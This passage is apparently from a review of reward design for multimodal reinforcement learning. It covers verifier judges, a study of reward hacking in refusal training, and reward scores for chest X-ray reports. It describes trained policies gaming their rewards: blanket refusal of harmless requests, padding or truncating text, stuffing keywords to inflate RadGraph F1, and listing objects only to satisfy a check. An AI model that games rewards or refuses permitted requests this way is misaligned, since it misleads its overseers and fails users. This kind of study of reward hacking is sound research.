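Some judges did not accept more wrong answers when given an explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of the wrong answers without an explanation and slightly more with one. Marking the evidence in the image can also mislead judges. In a separate test with 12 judges, adding a justification lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 73.0% to 57.5%, and adding a red box around the object named in the answer lowered it further, to 50.3%. The boxes in OmniVerifier-M1's training avoid this problem because a program compares them with known locations.

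### Measuring reward hacking

Any imperfect verifier leaves room for reward hacking, as with the captioners that wrote only ":description" or padded their text with praise. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a primary pattern in multimodal models is guessing from language without using the image. The survey attributes this to rewards that give too little feedback and to the models' reliance on text.

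Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared several rewards on the same four Qwen3-VL models, with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Their main task tests refusal rather than image description. The model sees an image and a request, and should answer if the request is harmless and refuse if it is risky. Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, labelled the requests and wrote the reference answers. The policies went through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO training on 649 requests.

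The three rewards use increasing amounts of information:

1. The first checks whether the response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". For a risky request, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. For a harmless one, answering earns 1.5 and refusing loses 1.5.
2. The second gives less weight to refusals and adds $3\sqrt{s}$ points, where $s$ is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response.
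3. The third adds a keyword check of visual evidence. A model lists what each image shows, about 19 items on average. The policy gains points for mentioning these items and loses points for content words found in neither the list nor the reference.

All three also subtract 0.01 points per word, among other small adjustments.

The first reward favours refusing even when a request is probably harmless. If a request has probability $p$ of being risky, refusing earns $3p-1.5(1-p)$ on average and answering earns the negative of that. Refusing is better when $p$ is above one third. In the training set, 36% of the requests were risky, so a policy that ignored both the image and the request would earn the most by refusing everything.

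Yao and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-235B evaluate the responses. The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained model's responses that this evaluator labels as hacking:

$$\mathrm{RHR}=\Pr[\text{hacking}]$$

The newly rewarded failure rate counts only the cases in which the training reward is higher for the trained model's response than for the fine-tuned model's response before reinforcement learning:

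$$\mathrm{NRFR}=\Pr[\text{hacking}\mid r(y_{\text{RL}})>r(y_{\text{SFT}})]$$

Suppose 40 of 100 responses count as hacking, and the reward rose for 60 of the 100, including 30 that count as hacking. Hacking then makes up 50% of the responses whose reward rose, compared with 40% of all responses, so the gains in reward go disproportionately to bad responses.

The second rate exceeded the first in several settings, so Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures. But the measure doesn't account for whether the earlier response was already a failure. If the model used to refuse a harmless request in forty words and now refuses it in eight, the length penalty gives the new refusal a higher score, and it counts as a newly rewarded failure.

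The evaluator also rated the responses from before and after training on a scale from 0 to 10, and this direct comparison is better evidence. With the first reward, the 2B model's average rating fell by 0.98 points. Even for the 32B model, 54.9% of the responses got worse.

### What the three rewards did

The table shows the reward hacking rate on 320 test requests.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
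|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With keywords from the reference | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With keywords for visual evidence as well | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Adding the reference helped at every size. The second reward also changed the points for refusing, but the threshold above which refusing scores better only moved from 33% to 36%, so the keywords probably explain most of the improvement. Some hacking remained even in the largest model. Its average rating rose by 0.22 points, but 26.4% of its responses were worse than before.

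Part of the measured improvement may come from the evaluation itself. The evaluator compares the response with the reference answer, which favours a policy trained to reuse the reference's words.

The keyword check of visual evidence made the hacking rate slightly worse at every size. Yao and colleagues suggest that the policy can satisfy the check by listing objects without using them to answer the request. The penalty in the third reward may also matter, since it applies to true details missing from the list as well as to false ones. Neither explanation has been tested directly, because the hacking rate doesn't count listed objects or false details.

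The 2.2-point increase at 2B amounts to seven responses, which could easily be chance. Chance is less likely given that the rate rose at all four model sizes, and that it rose from 30.6% to 36.7% at 2B in a second version of the experiment, which added borderline requests to both training and testing.

### Does the verifier's reliability decide the outcome?

Replacing the keywords with a judge had the opposite effect, lowering the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. For questions about charts, Qwen3-VL-235B checked whether each response was grounded in the image, and the response gained a point if it was and lost a point if it wasn't. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps if the verifier is reliable but does harm otherwise.

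They describe the two experiments as the same intervention with a different verifier, but the task differs too:

| Task | Reference keywords | Visual keywords added | Judge added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering or refusing, 2B | 25.5% | 27.7% | Not tried |
| Charts | 10.0% | Not tried | 8.5% |

The difference between the tasks could therefore explain the opposite results. On the refusal task, the right response often includes little about what is in the image, so rewarding the model for naming objects can interfere with the decision whether to refuse. Answering a chart question usually depends on reading the image correctly, so even a keyword check might have helped there.

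The judge's result also shares a weakness with *ClaimDiff-RL*, because the same model supplied the reward and measured the outcome, although here the prompts differed. The change is also small, since 1.5 points on a test of 320 questions would be about five responses.

The evaluator's definition of hacking limits what the study can show about hallucination. On the refusal task, the evaluator's instructions mainly cover needless refusals, stock phrases and generic answers, and none of the criteria cover false statements about the image. A policy could describe a toaster that isn't in the image, in an otherwise helpful answer, without raising the hacking rate.

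Other factors changed the hacking rate much more than the verifier did. With the first reward, going from a 2B to a 32B model lowered the rate by 24 percentage points, and adding reference keywords at 2B lowered it by 17. The training algorithm also affected it. In a stress test, the policy received a reward of 5 for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for almost any other response. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation.

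A verifier's reliability may still matter. In text-only mathematics, Yan and colleagues found that training with weak judges could leave a model worse than before. To test this for images, researchers would have to try both verifiers on both tasks and have people or an unrelated model count the failures.

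## What has radiology shown about rewards based on expert reports?

Radiologists write reports on the X-rays they read, so hospitals already have expert references for huge numbers of images. MIMIC-CXR, the collection behind most of this research, has 377,110 chest X-rays and 227,827 reports. Mistakes also matter more here than in descriptions of everyday photographs. A model that misses a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) could delay urgent treatment, and one that falsely reports a pneumothorax could lead to unnecessary treatment. To use these reports in a reward, developers need a score that compares the medical content of the model's text with that of the radiologist's report.

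### Four scores for comparing reports

Suppose the radiologist writes "Small left pleural effusion. Heart mildly enlarged. No pneumothorax." (A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.) The policy writes the same report but puts the effusion on the right.

CheXbert is a language model that labels a report for 14 observations, such as pleural effusion, pneumonia and an enlarged heart. The labels don't record which side a finding is on. CheXbert F1 compares the positive labels of the two reports. Both reports are positive for an effusion and an enlarged heart, so the policy's report gets a perfect score of 1.

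RadGraph F1 compares clinical entities, such as "effusion" and "pleural", and the relations between them. The simplest version matches only the entities. If the program extracts eight entities from each report and seven match, the score is 0.88. Stricter versions also require the relations to match, for example that "small" describes the effusion.

RadCliQ is a weighted combination of RadGraph F1, the similarity of the CheXbert labels, and two measures of wording similarity, BERTScore and BLEU. Its designers chose the combination to agree with radiologists' judgments. Lower scores are better, so developers use the negative of the score as the reward. If a report names the wrong side of the body, only one word is different, so its RadCliQ score is only slightly worse.

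GREEN uses a language model as a judge. The judge counts the findings that match and the clinically significant errors, such as false findings, missed findings and wrong locations:

$$\mathrm{GREEN}=\frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings}+\text{significant errors}}$$

If the judge counts the effusion as an error and the other two statements as matches, the GREEN score is 0.67. GREEN penalises this mistake most clearly of the four, but only if the judge detects it.

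### Training on each score

Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) compared several of these scores as rewards in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on a large set of chest X-ray data to make RadVLM, then trained it with GRPO using one reward at a time. GLEU is a word-overlap score similar to BLEU.

| Reward | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Characters per report |
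|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |

Training on RadGraph F1 improved RadGraph F1 but made every other measure worse. The reports shrank to less than half their length, another case of a policy learning to write less. Even RadGraph F1 rose more with the other three rewards. One possible reason is that the reward used the strictest version of RadGraph F1, while the evaluation used a more lenient one. The strict version gives credit only for exact matches, which may have favoured keeping a few stock phrases and dropping the rest.

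RadCliQ was the best reward on four of the seven measures in the full comparison. But one of those four is RadCliQ itself, and two others, CheXbert F1 and RadGraph F1, are similar to its components. GLEU, which uses no medical knowledge, did almost as well as a reward and produced the highest GREEN score, although Gundersen and colleagues caution that GREEN can favour longer reports.

The gains were also smaller for rare findings. The CheXbert column pools all the labels, so common findings dominate it. When each of the 14 observations counted equally, the RadCliQ reward raised CheXbert F1 only from 30.5 to 33.4. Several models trained without this reward scored higher, including LLaVA-Rad with 39.2.

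### Keyword stuffing and the case for BLEU-4

*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) describes a different way to exploit RadGraph F1. In its example, the reference report says the lungs are clear, there is no effusion or pneumonia, and the heart and bones are normal. A fluent report with the same content scores 0.50, but a string of repeated keywords beginning "lungs lungs clear clear" scores 0.75 because the program finds more matching entities in it. BLEU-4, which compares sequences of up to four words, correctly scores the fluent report higher, at 0.167 compared with 0.029.

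A policy can therefore raise RadGraph F1 by writing very little or by piling up clinical terms. Only the short reports are known to have come from training, since Guo and colleagues present the keyword string as an illustration. When they trained a model on RadGraph F1, its results on the other measures improved slightly. Their safeguards may explain why it didn't collapse as RadVLM did, though neither paper tests this. They weighted the KL penalty at 0.05 to 0.12, compared with 0.01 for RadVLM, and reset the policy every three epochs to the version with the best validation scores.

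Guo and colleagues also tried using F1 as the reward, calculated on labels from CheXpert, an older program that uses the same 14 observations. This reward made training collapse early. With so few labels per report, a change in one label can change the score sharply. If the reference has one positive finding, a report that names only that finding scores 1, and a report that misses it scores 0.

They chose BLEU-4 instead. To test whether it rewards medical accuracy, they sampled four reports for each of 2,130 X-rays and compared the advantages from BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1. The two had the same sign 75.6% of the time before training and 80.5% afterwards. BLEU-4 therefore pushed roughly one report in four or five in a different direction from the medical labels, but it was right often enough to help:

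| Reward | CheXpert precision | CheXpert recall | CheXpert F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 52.6% | 43.1% | 0.474 | 0.118 |
| RadGraph F1 | 52.9% | 44.0% | 0.480 | 0.123 |
| BLEU-4 | 56.9% | 45.5% | 0.506 | 0.143 |

The BLEU-4 reward raised both precision and recall, so the model did not reduce false findings just by reporting fewer findings. RadVLM also had good results with GLEU. In photograph captioning, however, training on word overlap increased hallucination in the strongest models. Radiologists use many standard phrases, so a difference in wording is probably more likely to reflect a difference in content in a radiology report than in a photograph caption. But word overlap, like the keyword reward in RLVRR, gives little weight to a "no" that reverses a finding.

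### Combining the scores

A policy that exploits one score will often do badly on another, so several groups combine several scores in the reward. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, trained UniRG-CXR on a reward that includes BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1. They added CheXprompt, in which a language model counts the clinical errors in a report. The number of errors fell steadily during training when the reward included CheXprompt, but fluctuated when it didn't.

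In the final test, GPT-4 found no errors in 21.3% of UniRG-CXR's reports, compared with 16.1% for MedVersa, an earlier system. It found four or more errors in 14.8% of UniRG-CXR's reports and 32.3% of MedVersa's. This test favours UniRG-CXR because it uses CheXprompt, which was also part of the model's training reward. UniRG-CXR's RaTEScore also improved, and this is a more independent check because RaTEScore was not part of the reward.

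RaTEScore might have become less reliable if it had been used as the reward. *Astra* (2026) tested four rewards for reports on three-dimensional CT scans. Training on RaTEScore greatly lowered the word-overlap scores, which the paper interprets as a sign of reward hacking.

*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines four rewards to train a model called ARIVE. Before writing its report, ARIVE selects regions of the X-ray, then examines and describes each one. One reward checks the boxes around these regions, two compare CheXbert labels (one for the reasoning and one for the report), and one uses RadGraph. The method, like BalCapRL, normalises each reward separately before adding them.

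The CheXbert rewards weight each observation in inverse proportion to the square root of its frequency, so an observation that is a quarter as common counts twice as much. On 142 test cases with detailed annotations, removing the weights from the CheXbert and box rewards lowered the average F1 across observations from 0.444 to 0.400, while the pooled F1 stayed at 0.505. On the full test set of abnormal X-rays, the average fell only from 0.408 to 0.400, so the benefit for rare findings may be small.

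Together, the four rewards raised GREEN on MIMIC-CXR from 0.320 to 0.360 and RadGraph F1 from 0.236 to 0.271. But GREEN had been 0.335 after ordinary fine-tuning on reports alone, so part of its gain only recovered what the model had lost by learning to write out its reasoning.

*Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation via Hybrid Natural Language and Clinical* (2026) proposes a model that lets users adjust the balance between false and missed findings after training.

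### Agreement between findings and impression

Radiology reports usually have a findings section, which describes what is visible, and an impression, which gives the conclusions. *RadHiera* (Du, Yang and Li, 2025) includes a reward for agreement between the two that needs no reference. A classifier extracts the positive labels from each section, and the policy gets 1 if every label in the impression also appears in the findings, and 0 otherwise.

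The rule catches an impression of pneumonia that has no basis in the findings. However, a policy that invents pneumonia in both sections still gets a reward of 1. The rule can also penalise good reasoning. If the findings describe an opacity in the lung and the impression correctly interprets it as pneumonia, the reward is 0 because the label "pneumonia" doesn't appear in the findings.

RadHiera therefore also compares the impression with the radiologist's. For each condition $c$, the policy gains $w_c$ for naming it correctly and loses $w_c$ for missing it or inventing it, with larger weights for dangerous conditions such as pneumothorax. If a condition has probability $p$ of being in the reference, the expected reward is $(2p-1)w_c$ for naming it and $-p\,w_c$ for leaving it out, so naming it is better when $p$ is above one third, whatever the weight. The larger weight makes the policy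 learn more from errors about a pneumothorax, but it doesn't lower the threshold for mentioning one.

| Rewards | CheXbert F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 0.332 | 0.747 |
| General report quality | 0.368 | 0.772 |
| Quality and consistency | 0.368 | 0.789 |
| Quality and impression | 0.359 | 0.821 |
| All three | 0.394 | 0.851 |

The impression reward improved the consistency measure more than the consistency reward did, even though the consistency reward applies the same rule as the measure. A policy with more accurate conclusions probably contradicts its own findings less often.

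### Checking one sentence at a time

A report can score well overall even if one of its sentences is dangerously wrong. In *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to estimate whether each sentence is correct. To get training labels, they had MAIRA-2, a report-writing model, describe X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Another model, RadNLI, then marked each sentence as correct if it followed from a sentence in the radiologist's report, and as hallucinated if it didn't.

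RadNLI is 80.0% accurate on its own test set, and many of its labels are therefore probably wrong. The best verifier agreed with these labels 75.2% of the time. True statements also count as hallucinations if the radiologist left them out of the report.

The verifier's input includes the patient's clinical context and the sentences so far, but not the X-ray, so its scores can only reflect plausibility. Thomas and colleagues used it to select reports, not as a training reward. Discarding the 10% of reports with the lowest scores raised CheXbert F1 from 0.329 to 0.344. Picking the report with the highest average score out of 128 gave an F1 of only 0.308. F1 rose to 0.357 when they first grouped the reports by their CheXbert labels and picked from the group with the highest total score. This works much like a vote among the reports, so the vote may explain more of the gain than the verifier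 does.

If a developer used this verifier as a reward, the policy could raise its score by writing what is usually true of similar patients. For example, "no pneumothorax" is correct for most X-rays, but it is a dangerous mistake for the few patients who have one.

### What the report leaves out

Radiologists don't list every normal finding. "No pleural effusion" records that the radiologist found none, but a report that doesn't mention effusions doesn't show whether there was one. Scores therefore need a rule for findings that the report doesn't mention. *REVA-PO*, for example, counts "absent", "uncertain" and "not mentioned" all as negative. If a model correctly reports an effusion that the radiologist didn't mention, it is scored as having invented it.

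*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the treatment of unmentioned findings matters. The policy looks at an X-ray and fills in a checklist of 12 findings, but may leave some out. A second model sees only the checklist and decides whether it supports a sentence from a radiologist's report. The policy gets a reward of 1 if this verdict agrees with a label extracted from the report.

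Eight checking models were tested on true statements, such as "no pleural effusion", about findings the checklist didn't mention. One model accepted 1% of these statements and another accepted 97%. During training, a program entered every unmentioned finding as absent and put the findings in a fixed order. The table shows how much training appeared to help with and without this step. The measure is the share of correct sentences accepted minus the share of incorrect ones accepted, in percentage points.

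| Checking model | Gain with the checklist as written | Gain with missing findings entered as absent |
|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| An independent medical model | 7.0 | 3.1 |

The same checklists appeared better or worse depending on how the checking model interpreted unmentioned findings. The difference between the two models' changes is statistically clear, although neither change is clear on its own. On new patients, the policy still gained 11.8 points when the independent model applied the checklists as written, so it had learned something about the images.

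Reports also contain information that the current X-ray can't show. Radiologists often compare it with an earlier one and write that an effusion is "unchanged" or "new". A policy that sees only one image can learn to write these phrases, but it has no evidence for them. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) gives examples of such comparisons in reports by MAIRA-2 and another model, Lingshu. Gundersen and colleagues removed references to earlier scans from their test reports. Liu and colleagues instead gave UniRG-CXR the earlier image and report, which improved its results. UniRG-CXR clearly beat a baseline that copied the earlier report, while GPT-5 barely did.

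Like the labels behind POPE, a radiologist's report can be wrong. In one case from *Comparative Evaluation*, the original report missed effusions on both sides.

### What radiologists made of the trained models

The evaluations of RadVLM, REVA-PO and RadHiera relied on automatic scores, but radiologists graded reports by ARIVE and UniRG-CXR. For ARIVE, one radiologist graded reports on 100 cases from 1 (unusable) to 5 (directly usable) without knowing their source. The original reports averaged 3.88, ARIVE's averaged 3.47, and those by Qwen3.5, a much larger general-purpose model, averaged 3.51.

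ARIVE had beaten Qwen3.5 on every automatic measure of clinical content, so the automatic scores overstated its advantage. Qwen3.5 made 216 observations that weren't in the original reports, while ARIVE made 66. Huang and colleagues suggest that the radiologist, who could see the X-ray, accepted some of these observations as true, while the automatic scores counted them as errors. The radiologist also found clinically significant errors in 8 of another 100 ARIVE reports, and in 11 when the model's reasoning was available.

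Four radiologists compared UniRG-CXR with GPT-5, MedGemma and MedVersa. They rated UniRG-CXR highest and found the fewest false findings and omissions in its reports. Their agreement was moderate (0.54). Neither study had radiologists grade the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so the grades don't show how much of the quality came from the reward.
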